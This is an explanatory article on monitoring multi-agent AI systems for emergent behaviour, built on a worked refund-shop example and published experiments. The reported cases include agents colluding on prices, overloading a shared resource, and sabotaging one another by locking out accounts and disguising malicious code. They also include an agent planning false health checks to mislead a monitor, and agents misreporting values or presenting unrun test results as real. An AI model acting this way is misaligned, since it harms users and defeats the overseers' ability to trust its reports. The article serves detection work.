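# Detecting emergent behaviour in multi-agent AI systems from outcome distributions, interaction graphs and output variance

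## What emergent behaviour is and what a monitor can see

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages, share files or otherwise affect one another's work. Developers build them for software engineering, data analysis, social simulation and many other tasks. The group can do things that nobody told any of its members to do. For example, one agent's error can grow as it passes along a chain, or agents that are supposed to judge separately can settle on a single answer. Detecting this requires measuring the group, but most current safety techniques govern how one model responds to one input (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*).

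### Agents, workflows and traces

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM agent as a large language model (LLM), which produces text, combined with a harness, which is the ordinary program code around it. The harness writes the prompt, passes the model's output to tools such as a database or a browser, returns the results to the model and keeps track of the task. It repeats this cycle without a person having to approve each step. Two agents can run on the same model but do different jobs because their harnesses supply different instructions and information.

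A workflow is a repeated task that passes through several agents and ends in a recorded result. The calculations from here on use an invented example, with invented figures, of an online shop that receives 1,000 refund requests a day. An intake agent reads each customer's message and opens a case. A research agent collects the order, the delivery record and the shop's rules, and a decision agent proposes to pay, to refuse or to pass the case to a human employee. Twenty review agents, all copies of one model, then check the proposals, 50 cases each. A review agent that finds a gap in the file can return the case to the research agent. A payment agent carries out the approved refunds. On a normal day the shop pays 70% of requests, refuses 20% and passes 10% to a human employee.

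The trace of a run is the time-stamped record of its messages, tool calls, file changes and result. For one refund, it might show that the intake agent opened the case at 09:02, the research agent looked up the order, and the decision agent proposed payment. It might then show that the review agent returned the case because the delivery date was missing, the research agent made a second look-up, and the money went out at 09:06. A monitor works from traces, so anything else it reports about the agents, such as a motive or a plan, is inferred.

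### The dispute over the word "emergent"

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interaction between agents and that nobody specified for any single agent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) illustrates the simplest form with a mechanical watch, whose movement shows the time although no gear does so alone. A monitor looks for emergent effects that, unlike the watch's, no designer wanted.

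Researchers disagree about how broadly to use the word "emergent". The older usage ties it to interaction. Van Duijn and colleagues recount a classic example from agent-based modelling, a field that simulates populations of simple programs. In the naming game, agents that meet in pairs arrive at a shared vocabulary without a central authority supplying one. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) applies the same standard to experiments with language models, requiring agents to react to the specific actions of others or to an environment that others have shaped. Some published work on herd behaviour fails this test because the researchers put a sentence such as "10 others chose A" into one agent's prompt and recorded its choice. This shows how a model responds to a sentence but leaves open what ten interacting agents would do.

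Bisconti and colleagues add a condition about harm. They define "emergent systemic risk" as a collective property that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, cannot be detected by single-model evaluations, and reduces safety, reliability or accountability. By this definition, useful and dangerous group behaviour can have the same origin. The definition is conceptual, and they present no experiments with it.

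Researchers who study single models use "emergent" more loosely, for an ability that stays at chance level until models reach a certain size and then improves rapidly. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute over these jumps, including the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that some of them disappear when researchers replace an all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. Similarly, if the shop records only "paid" or "refused", a slow drift in how strictly the agents read the rules may stay invisible for weeks and then look like a sudden change.

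In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) object that claims of emergence in the multi-agent literature are mostly descriptive. Researchers let a system run and report what looked interesting, with no benchmark to define or measure the effect. Loose prompts, hallucinations and memory failures make real coordination hard to tell from coincidence. In their slides on the paper, La Malfa and colleagues also ask researchers to separate weak emergence, which the parts can explain, from strong emergence, which would require new laws. This distinction makes little difference to a monitor. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* leaves strong emergence out of its examples on the grounds that no multi-agent system appears to show it, so an investigator can expect to explain emergent behaviour by what the agents read and wrote, provided that the trace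 is complete.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues that large-scale properties are never enough to establish emergence in systems that learn without a description of the local mechanism that produces them. A jump in refusals at the shop would therefore be a reason to investigate, but it would become evidence of emergent behaviour only once someone had shown which exchanges between agents produced it.

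Training complicates the search for a mechanism because, as van Duijn and colleagues note, agents that settle on a norm may have developed it among themselves or merely retrieved it from the human texts on which their models were trained. Their example is Project Sid, a simulation that placed up to 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft. The agents took up roles such as farmer and guard and followed rules on taxation, all of which the training data presumably describe at length. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) treats the two sources as inseparable, arguing that emergent phenomena come from trained tendencies combined with a social situation. That view seems more workable for someone who runs a system, because a tendency that appears only when agents interact needs watching whatever its origin.

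Critics also warn against reading human social life into agent logs. Moltbook, a network where agents post and comment while people mostly watch, illustrates the problem. In early 2026 it drew wide attention for posts about machine consciousness and new religions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used a forced shutdown on 31 January to compare activity before the break, just after the restart and later on. The dramatic posts came overwhelmingly from agents that showed strong signs of direct human prompting. Agents almost never returned each other's comments, and reciprocity was 23 times lower than in human social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) nevertheless found the short paths and overall connectedness that people associate with a community, and *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found posts with over 730,000 points but no comparably deep debate. High popularity scores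 and a well-connected interaction graph are therefore weak evidence of coordination. A monitor that looks only for human patterns could also miss social behaviour, since *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* allows that agents may interact socially in ways that look nothing like human conversation.

In practice, this affects how findings are worded. A trace can confirm that "Agent 7 quoted the price in agent 3's message", but "Agent 7 colluded with agent 3" is a hypothesis about several such statements and needs a test. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers a test that distinguishes a mere collection of agents from an integrated group without attributing human-like thought to either.

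### Feedback loops and convergence

In a feedback loop, an agent's output passes through other agents and later returns to it as input. Similarly, when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound and sends it back to be amplified again, until a small noise becomes a howl. For agents, the loop gain is the average number of new rounds that one round of the loop sets off. Activity dies out by itself if the gain is below 1, but not if it is 1 or more.

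Convergence is a fall over time in the differences between agents' outputs or choices. If guests at a party privately write down how many sweets they think are in a jar, their answers will be widely scattered. If they call out their guesses one after another, the later ones tend to gather around the earlier ones. Guesses can also move together when nobody is listening to the others, for example if the host dims the lights and everyone sees the jar less clearly. The dim light is then a common cause, an outside factor that changes all the guesses at once.

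An inspector who checks each agent separately can miss both patterns. Suppose the research agent answers every returned case with two documents, and the review agent assesses each document separately and sends back 60% of them. Two documents is a reasonable answer, and each rejection may be correct. But multiplying the two agents' rates shows that each return leads on average to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 further returns, so 100 returns become 120, then 144, and after ten rounds about 620. With one document per answer, each return would lead on average to 0.6 further returns, and the same 100 would produce only 150 more in total before the activity stopped.

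For convergence, suppose that each of the 20 reviewers misreads five of 100 new kinds of receipt. A second copy that rereads a case catches 95% of the first one's mistakes if the copies err independently, but none if all 20 misread the same five kinds. In both situations the inspector finds five errors in 100 for each copy, and the shop's overall error rate can also be the same, so only a comparison across copies reveals the difference.

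In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson observes that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members and may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has. Checking individual agents is still useful because faulty agents often cause problems.

### What the monitoring methods ask

Methods that check whether results have changed use the outcome distribution, which is how often each possible result of a workflow occurs over a stated period. At the shop, that means comparing this week's split between paid, refused and passed-on cases with the usual 70, 20 and 10%. These methods need no access to messages and can detect a change from any source, including sources nobody thought of. They cannot identify the source, because new customers, a new model version and a runaway loop may all raise refusals.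 They also miss changes that do not affect the totals, such as the five misread receipts.

To find out which agents affect which, an analyst draws an interaction graph, where points are agents and shared resources, and arrows are messages or other influence. The shop's graph runs from intake to research, decision, review and payment, with an arrow from review back to research that forms a loop. Bisconti and colleagues report that test environments for multi-agent systems already log such graphs and use them to calculate measures such as how central each agent's influence is. An arrow for a message shows contact but not necessarily influence, because the receiving agent may have ignored what it read. Agents can also influence one another through a shared file that the graph omits.

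Output variance is how much outputs differ between agents, or between repeated runs of one agent, on comparable inputs. A monitor can track it to see whether agents are becoming alike. The shop could give the same 50 test cases to all 20 reviewers every month and count the cases on which they disagree. A fall from eight to one would indicate convergence. The starting level matters because copies of one model resemble each other from the outset. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game-building exercise in which 18 of 30 agents on the same model gave a branch of their code exactly the same name. Reviewers may also agree because the cases are easy.

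### Baseline, false alarms, power and delay

All these methods compare new behaviour with a baseline, the record of acceptable behaviour. If a faulty loop was already running while the shop collected its baseline, the monitor will classify the loop as normal, so someone has to check that the baseline cases are acceptable before relying on them.

Outcomes vary from day to day even when a workflow is working normally. If the shop refuses an average of 20% of 1,000 daily requests, and each decision is independent of the others, the number of refusals will vary around 200 with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 12.6. A day with 212 refusals is therefore normal. The shop has to choose how far the count can be from 200 before it triggers an alarm.

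That choice sets the false alarm rate, which is the share of checks that raise an alarm when nothing has changed. It also sets the power, which is the probability that a check raises an alarm when a change of a given size has occurred. Detection delay is the time between a change and the first alarm it causes. The table gives approximate values for two limits, assuming one check a day and a true rise in refusals from 20% to 23%.

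| Alarm when refusals stray from 200 by more than | False alarm rate | Power | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations (about 25) | 4.4%, or one day in 23 | 63% | 1.6 days |
| 3 standard deviations (about 38) | 0.3%, or about one day a year | 29% | 3.5 days |

The wider limit spares the staff about 15 pointless investigations a year but delays detection by about two days. The monitor's power to detect a change depends heavily on the change's size, so the absence of an alarm is evidence only against changes large enough for the monitor to catch. With the wider limit, a jump to 30% refusals would almost certainly trigger an alarm on the first day, while a rise to 21%, ten extra refusals a day, would go unnoticed for about two months on average.

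These figures assume that the requests are independent. Twenty reviewers that share a model may well make errors together, which would make the daily count vary more than the formula predicts and cause more false alarms. It is safer to measure how much the count varies on ordinary days and set the limits from that.

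## Which behaviours to look for and what traces they leave

Inspectors can judge a monitor only if its target is stated. If they are told to watch for anything emergent, they cannot decide whether an alarm was right. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for multi-agent workflows in organisations, defines each target as an operation and a property that the operation must preserve. In its main example, several service agents can each pay a customer a small credit, and the company caps the total. If, for instance, each agent may pay up to $20 and the cap is $40, three agents who pay $15 each exceed the cap even though each stays within its own limit.

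One agent could have broken the cap alone by paying $45, so a broken cap does not prove that interaction was responsible. Ma and colleagues therefore count an interaction failure only if the trace shows where the agents' work interacted, how that contributed to the violation, and that the property no longer held at the end. They require specific steps from the trace as evidence for each point, and they leave a case unassessed if there is too little.

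Six behaviours have enough experimental evidence to serve as first targets. Anthropic staged all six in its August 2026 experiments, using groups of its Claude models.

### Similar choices

Agents that run on the same model and receive similar information tend to make similar choices. For example, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of code the same name. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When it asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then had similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

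Output variance is the natural measure here because it is low from the first choice, before anything has gone wrong. The interaction graph may show nothing, since copies of one model can agree without exchanging messages. The problem appears late in outcomes, and mainly in their spread. Suppose each of the refund shop's 20 reviewers has a 5% chance on any day of adopting a faulty procedure. If they choose independently, an average of one reviewer a day adopts it, and five or more do so on only about one day in 400. If they always choose alike, the average is still one a day, but no reviewer adopts it on 19 days in 20 and all 20 adopt it on the remaining day.

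### Price coordination

Economists use the Bertrand game to study price competition. Sellers offer the same product, and the seller with the lowest price gets the sale. Sellers with equal costs should undercut each other until the price is close to cost. Anthropic ran versions with three to eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

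Equal prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because honest competition between sellers with equal costs also produces them. Collusion and competition differ in how far the price stays above cost, so the monitor needs cost data as well as prices. In the version without direct channels, a graph of messages would have been empty, so the analyst would have to include the listings board as a node, with arrows from each seller to the board and back.

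Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave three sellers a unit cost of 10 and let them post prices and messages for ten rounds. They counted a run as collusive if prices kept rising or stayed at 15 or more. Sellers colluded in one of five runs with plain instructions, in none of five when the prompt also recommended long-term returns, and in three of five when it added a patient, reward-seeking persona. They suggest that the persona matters, but if the three collusive runs were spread at random across the ten runs in the last two conditions, all three would fall in the same condition one time in six.

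Their formal definition of collusion also requires that a seller who undercuts the others gains nothing in the long run, which the price criterion does not test. A monitor with a full price history could test this by checking how the other sellers respond after one cuts its price.

### Overloading a shared resource

Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. Agents that had no other way to coordinate started background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per job.

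In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, agents have an incentive to request too much computing power. Five agents share 20 units per round. If their requests total R units and R is above 20, each agent receives its request multiplied by (20/R)². When every agent asks for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, it gets about 5.6 and the others get about 2.8 each. When all five ask for 8, each gets only 2. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the agents' goals, including one that put staying within capacity first, and none of them eliminated the overload.

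The clearest trace of agents overloading a shared resource is that completed jobs fall while requests rise. Under ordinary heavy demand, completed jobs should rise with requests until the system is full. The interaction graph would show many arrows into the resource and few between agents. Output variance might also be low, with agents making similar requests at similar times.

### Escalating conflict

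Agents can come into conflict when their users give reasonable instructions that cannot all succeed. Anthropic gave three copies of one model access to the same server and asked each to rewrite the server's Python program in a different language, without mentioning the other two. It ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model tested. The agents soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction. They disabled accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

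Anthropic sorted the endings into four types: force (one agent locks the others out), passivity (all but one give up), truce, and no settlement. With Mythos 5, one of its newer models, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended in force or no settlement.

A peaceful ending can hide earlier conflict between agents or unmet user requests. In some episodes with Mythos models, one agent locked out the others and later restored their access, so a record of the final state alone would show the truce but not the lockout. In others, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. The losers accepted the result peacefully, but two of the three users did not get what they had asked for.

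An interaction graph built from messages would miss most of the fighting, which took place through accounts, processes and files on the shared server. A trace of the server would show agents taking turns undoing one another's changes, and the server's program switching between languages over time. Some agents also planned to falsify signs a monitor might read. One Opus 4.6 agent proposed having its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript in routine health checks, so that a rival's script would leave it alone. A monitor relying on those checks would have recorded the wrong program as running.

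### Premature consensus

Anthropic used a task that psychologists call a hidden profile to test whether groups of agents can pool private facts. Four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts that all four hold favour the wrong option, but each agent also holds private facts that together favour the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of the other models did worse than a coin toss because their discussions followed the misleading shared facts.

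A vote count would show only strong agreement, just as it would in an easy case, so the messages are more informative. An analyst who knows which facts each agent started with can check whether the agent mentioned them and whether other agents took them up. Fewer look-ups before a decision are another possible sign. In a simulated incident review by Ma et al., a colleague wrongly blamed an outside supplier for a fault. The final report repeated the accusation in 1.7% of runs when the colleague was an intern and in 20% when the colleague was a vice-president with power over the reviewers. The reviewers also opened fewer evidence records when the accusation came from the vice-president. A follow-up with 48 runs suggested that the vice-president's power explained the effect, rather than the title, but it was too small to be conclusive (p = 0.07).

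Huang and colleagues found a sharper effect in a chain of five medical agents, the third of which had instructions to favour a wrong treatment. The chain rejected that treatment in all ten runs. It adopted the treatment in all ten runs when the prompts of the last two agents described the third agent as highly experienced, even though they also warned that the third agent could be wrong.

Huang and colleagues' study of majority pressure shows why a monitor needs individual judgments as well as the final decision. Ten agents assessed a false news story, and a summary agent declared it true in six of ten runs. In four of those six runs, more agents had called the story false than true, so a simple majority does not explain the summary agent's error there, although Huang and colleagues suggest that it followed a misguided majority.

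Agents can also trust too readily. In another Anthropic test, one agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. At the highest rates of lying, accuracy fell to 62% for Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. Because the scouts were scripted, the test covers one model's behaviour, not a group's. Still, it shows that a monitor should not reward disagreement for its own sake, since a group that distrusts every lone dissenter will also ignore the one agent with the decisive fact.

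### Withdrawal from cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains, but both players do badly if both defect. When Anthropic had agents play it repeatedly and let them talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. The outcome data would show a sudden drop, and the variance between agents would be low both before and after the drop.

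Agents can also withdraw from work while continuing to talk. Huang and colleagues gave three agents five rounds to divide three compulsory steps of a project, with one step per agent. In nine of 18 runs, the agents left at least one step unclaimed, including every run in which two of the steps carried very low rewards. They kept exchanging messages but left the unattractive steps for another agent to take. The problem would therefore have shown up in a list of unclaimed tasks but not in a count of messages.

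### The game-building experiment

Anthropic's largest test of cooperation shows that an outcome measure can look good even when agents are isolated. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine and access to a forum and a shared code repository. Anthropic compared five Claude models and three prompts: one told the agents to form their own teams, one prescribed the types of team, and one made a single agent chief executive. The prompts made little difference.

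The outcome measure was the share of pull requests that the agents merged by the end. A pull request is a proposal to add a set of changes to the common code, and merging it makes the changes part of the project. The second measure, code sharing, describes how far agents worked on the same files. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. An agent's score is the average over its files, and files count for more if the agent wrote more of them. If pᵢ is the share of file i that the agent wrote, the score is

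Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ pᵢ.

An agent that wrote all of one file and a quarter of another scores (0 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 1.25 = 0.15, while an agent that wrote a quarter of each of two files scores 0.75. Anthropic reported the median agent's score in each group.

With 80 agents, the groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but completed few of them, because agents made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them. The groups running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but their merge rate alone overstates how well they solved this problem. The median agent had written nearly all of the code in its own files, so there was little to conflict. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, though its sharing was still low in absolute terms.

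A monitor that tracked only merges would have passed Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. One that tracked only code sharing could have rated the older models higher because their agents worked on the same files, without detecting that most of this work came to nothing. Neither monitor would have caught the duplicated branch names in an early version of the experiment, which comparing outputs reveals immediately. Neither would have measured the quality of the games, which were all bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that did not suit human players.

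Isolation is not always a fault, because some work divides into independent parts. In a search for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic compared 45 agents that shared a forum with agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone. With Mythos Preview, the connected group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The connected group found about three times as many per token, but about half of its finds lay outside the directories assigned to the separate agents, and within those directories the two methods performed about equally. Comparing outcomes can mislead when the groups had different tasks.

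### How often the behaviours occurred in simulations

Huang and colleagues built 15 scenarios, each with fixed rules and a failure criterion set in advance. They then varied conditions such as payments, status cues, or which agent could see what. Failure rates ranged from zero to 100%. Two agents that tried to get a secret number past a censor never succeeded in ten runs. An agent that relayed map data to a partner, and could gain by steering the partner away from good squares, misreported values in all eight runs.

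One of the most useful results compares multi-agent workflows with a single-agent baseline. Given an ambiguous request, GPT-4o on its own asked what the user meant, but the agents in travel-booking and trading workflows built on the same model never asked and acted on a guess. The comparison ties the failure to the workflow. Testing the workflow alone would not show whether the model ever asks.

Ma and colleagues identified 13 risks and simulated five of them with ten models from seven companies in 1,158 runs, including follow-up tests. The table gives the main results.

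| Simulated workflow | What counted as failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Service agents pay credits to one customer | Total exceeds the shared cap | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| Reviewers handle a vice-president's false claim | Report blames the supplier | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Details of a discount pass through several records | Email misstates whether the discount was approved or submitted | 38 of 150 (25%) |
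| A relay agent asks a specialist with wider access | Requester receives restricted data | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Agents assign a contract to a reviewer | Reviewer with the necessary policy evidence is bypassed | 149 of 240 (62%) |

No model was safest throughout, and rates varied widely. Models breached the cap in anywhere from a third of their runs to all of them, though each model had only six runs. Ma and colleagues recorded separately whether something went wrong during the run, whether a later step stopped it, and whether the workflow still completed its task. In the discount workflow, later steps stopped 60 of 96 errors before they reached the customer. A monitor that checked only the final emails would miss those 60 errors, which show how heavily the workflow depends on its later checks. In the data-access workflow, by contrast, the relay passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 improper disclosures.

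### What carries over to deployed systems

These percentages describe situations that researchers designed to make failure possible, and often likely. Huang and colleagues wrote the biased medical expert into the prompt, and Ma and colleagues included an opportunistic customer in their credit simulation. A company therefore cannot use either study to estimate its own failure rate. Huang and colleagues also ran many of their conditions only three to five times. Three failures in three runs are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as low as about 30%.

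Agents' behaviour also depends on the model they run on. Several of Huang and colleagues' scenarios used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a warehouse scenario that penalised idleness, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash left its assigned role in nine of ten runs, while one using GPT-4o mini never did. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own agents did, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

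Existing controls also change how often failures occur. After Ma and colleagues altered their workflows, for instance by making the relay agent pass on the requester's permissions, the original failures recurred in only three of 100 new runs. They tested the repairs with a single fixed set-up. Fresh audits reported 30 other findings, so the repaired workflows still had problems.

Some evidence suggests that similar patterns occur elsewhere. Anthropic based its conflict experiment on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment. Ma and colleagues had an AI auditor read 100 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks that other researchers had built, and it reported 29 problems, at least one per framework. In one trace, an agent predicted a test's output without having run the test and passed the prediction to a second agent, which treated it as a real result and declared the software fixed. Ma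 and colleagues confirmed that every quotation in these reports appears in the traces, but this does not show that each diagnosis is correct. In their own simulations, the auditor found all 44 planted failures but also reported problems in 33 of 56 runs with no planted failure. Some of those problems may have been genuine.

Simulations are therefore more useful for choosing which behaviours to look for than for predicting how often they will happen. The table lists hypotheses about the traces each behaviour leaves. A monitoring team should test them on runs where it already knows whether the behaviour occurred.

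| Behaviour | Outcomes | Interaction graph | Output variance | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar choices | Normal average, but failures come in clusters | Few or no messages before the choice | Low from the start | One option is clearly best |
| Price coordination | Prices stay well above cost | Private messages, or influence through a public listing | Prices nearly equal | Sellers have costs that the monitor omits |
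| Overloading a shared resource | Requests rise while completed jobs fall | Many arrows into one resource, few between agents | Requests alike in size and timing | The resource has a technical fault |
| Escalating conflict | Repeated reversals, with some users' tasks unfinished | Agents alternately change the same files, programs or accounts | Shared product switches between versions | Staff ordered the reversals |
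| Premature consensus | More errors on cases with known answers | Private facts go unmentioned or get no response | Votes agree early | The evidence is clear |
| Withdrawal from cooperation | Unclaimed tasks or a sudden fall in joint results | Fewer exchanges, or exchanges that assign no work | Many agents stop or defer at once | There is less work to do |
| Isolation | Normal completion rate | Agents edit only their own files | May look normal | The task divides cleanly |

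## Recording messages, shared files and outcomes

A team can look for these traces only if it recorded the right details while the agents were working. For example, if the refund shop keeps only final decisions, nobody can later count how often reviewers returned cases.

### What each record needs

The most important field is a run identifier, a code that the harness attaches to a case at the start and that stays with the case through every hand-off. Without it, no one could reliably tell which messages in a day's log belong to which of 1,000 refund cases.

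| Field | What the team cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Put the steps of one case together |
| Sender and receiver | Draw arrows between agents |
| Time | Check that a message came before the action it supposedly caused |
| Content, or a fingerprint of it | Check whether the receiver reused what it read |
| Tool calls and their results | Distinguish an agent's mistake from a tool's wrong answer |
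| Reads and writes of shared storage, with the file version | Find influence between agents that exchange no messages |
| Model, prompt and tool versions | Distinguish a change in group behaviour from a software update |
| Input type | Distinguish a change in the agents from a change in the customers |
| Final result | Calculate the outcome distribution |

A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Identical texts give the same code, and changing a single character changes the code.

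The harness should write these records, because an agent's account of its own work may be wrong. For instance, a log of tool calls would show that the agent in Ma and colleagues' audit had predicted its test result without running the test.

### One refund as a log

The log below covers one invented case, R-0412, a claim for a damaged kettle. All the agents use model version M3 and prompt version P7.

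| Time | Agent | Action | Receiver or resource | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:05 | Intake | Message | Research | New claim, damaged item |
| 09:02:20 | Research | Look-up | Order database | Bought 3 May, $40 |
| 09:02:40 | Research | Read | Shared notes, version 18 | Advice on carriers |
| 09:03:00 | Research | Message | Decision | Order file |
| 09:03:20 | Decision | Message | Reviewer 7 | Proposes payment |
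| 09:04:00 | Reviewer 7 | Message | Research | Returned, delivery date missing |
| 09:04:30 | Research | Look-up | Delivery database | Delivered 6 May |
| 09:04:50 | Research | Write | Shared notes, version 19 | "Carrier B's files lack delivery dates" |
| 09:05:00 | Research | Message | Decision | Completed file |
| 09:05:20 | Decision | Message | Reviewer 7 | Proposes payment |
| 09:05:50 | Reviewer 7 | Message | Payment | Approved |
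| 09:06:00 | Payment | Tool call | Bank | $40 paid |

The team summarises each run in one line of the outcome table. The line for this run would be "R-0412, damaged item, M3, P7, one return, paid". Counting the results across all 1,000 lines gives the day's split between paid, refused and passed-on cases. The returns column is worth keeping because a case sent back five times and one that goes straight through can both end as "paid".

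To build the interaction graph, the team counts messages by sender and receiver. R-0412 adds two messages from research to decision and two from decision to reviewer 7. It adds one each from intake to research, from reviewer 7 back to research, and from reviewer 7 to payment. The totals over many runs are the arrows' weights, which an analyst can use to calculate graph measures.

The shared notes need their own node in the interaction graph. Suppose that at 11:00 reviewer 12, working on case R-0563, reads version 19 of the notes and starts approving carrier B's cases without a delivery date. The research agent never sent reviewer 12 a message, and the two worked on different cases, so neither the message counts nor the run identifiers connect them, but the file version does. The file version also rules out false connections, because a reviewer that had read only version 18 could not have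 picked up the remark added in version 19.

Treating the file as a point also keeps the graph readable. If the research agent and all 20 reviewers read and write the notes, linking every pair of agents directly would take up to 21 × 20 = 420 arrows, while linking each agent to the file would take at most 42.

### Tracing standards

Teams can use an existing format such as OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It stores each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time and the identifier of the operation that triggered it. Related spans form a trace and share one identifier, which programs can pass along with their requests. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add common names for details such as the model and the tool. A trace suits the chain from intake to payment, but Reviewer 12's reading of the notes would normally fall in a separate one.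 The shop would have to record the file version and use it to link the two traces.

Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is for testing AI models rather than running live services. According to Bisconti and colleagues, each message in Inspect carries data about its origin, which lets investigators reconstruct chains of cause and effect. These data show which agents were in contact, but not necessarily whether one influenced another.

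Bisconti and colleagues also propose the "intent-opacity rate", the share of outputs whose rationale nobody can reconstruct from the records. A team could use it to check its own logs. If an inspector samples 100 of the shop's decisions and cannot explain 15 of them from the log, the rate is 15%.

### Full content or metadata, all runs or a sample

A message's metadata is its sender, receiver, time and size, without the text. It takes little space, exposes less about customers, and is enough to count returns or find a loop. But it cannot show that an agent misquoted a rule or left out the deciding fact, as agents did in Anthropic's hidden-profile task. Fingerprints match only exact copies. "Delivered 6 May" and "arrived on the 6th of May" have unrelated fingerprints, so they can't be used to trace a claim that each agent rewords. One compromise is to keep the metadata for a long time and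 the full text for a few weeks, with restricted access.

Sampling saves more space but can destroy the connections between records. If the shop keeps a random 10% of messages, it will keep all three messages in a three-message chain only once in 1,000 times (0.1³). If it keeps all the messages from a random 10% of cases, it retains 10% of such chains. But it would keep both R-0412 and R-0563, which are linked through the shared notes, only 1% of the time. Reads and writes of shared files are therefore worth logging for every case.

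Small samples also miss rare events and modest changes. If five cases a day contain a runaway loop, a 10% sample includes at least one of them on about 41% of days. In a sample of 100 cases, refusals average 20 with a standard deviation of 4, so a rise to 23 is within ordinary variation. Among all 1,000 cases, the same rise adds 30 refusals, or 2.4 standard deviations. Final results take almost no space, so the shop can keep them all.

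If the shop kept only the cases that ended badly, it would discard R-0412, which was paid after a return, and have no ordinary cases to compare with the bad ones.

### Collecting a baseline

Live records show how much outcomes vary when customers, cases and agents all vary. To isolate the agents' contribution, the team can replay the same cases several times with the same model, prompts, tools and databases. It also has to restore the shared notes before each replay, or the agents will start with advice left over from the previous one.

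Suppose the shop replays 200 past cases 20 times, and the agents refuse 40 of them on average. If the decisions were independent, the standard deviation between replays would be at most √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 5.7. It would be lower if most cases had an obvious answer, because those would end the same way every time. Chance would not easily explain a measured value of 9. Either something differed between replays, or decisions within a replay influenced one another, for example because later reviewers followed an early note.

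Runs with isolated agents help to separate these explanations. The team gives each reviewer the same complete case files but withholds the shared notes and other reviewers' messages. If the reviewers disagree on eight of 50 cases when isolated but on only one when they share notes, the notes are a likely reason for the agreement. If they disagree on one case under both conditions, they were already similar before they interacted.

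Each version of the model and prompts needs its own baseline. Suppose the old version refuses 20% of requests and a new one refuses 26%. If the shop moves half its requests to the new version, the overall refusal rate rises to 23%, although neither version has changed its behaviour. A change in the mix of requests can have the same effect. If agents refuse 10% of requests about damaged items and 30% of requests from customers who changed their minds, the overall rate rises from 20% to 23% when the second type grows from 50% to 65% of the total. Recording the version and input type for each request makes both explanations easy to check.

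### What one run can establish

A group of agents can develop in an unusual direction by chance, so a single run is a poor baseline. Emergence World, a 2026 simulation by the agent company Emergence, illustrates this. Verdict reports that Emergence ran five simulated worlds in parallel for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same starting conditions, tools and rules. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

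| Models in the world | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No recorded violence |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 criminal events, and all ten agents dead within four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts |
| GPT-5-mini | No functioning society |
| Mixed | Claude-based agents committed theft and intimidation |

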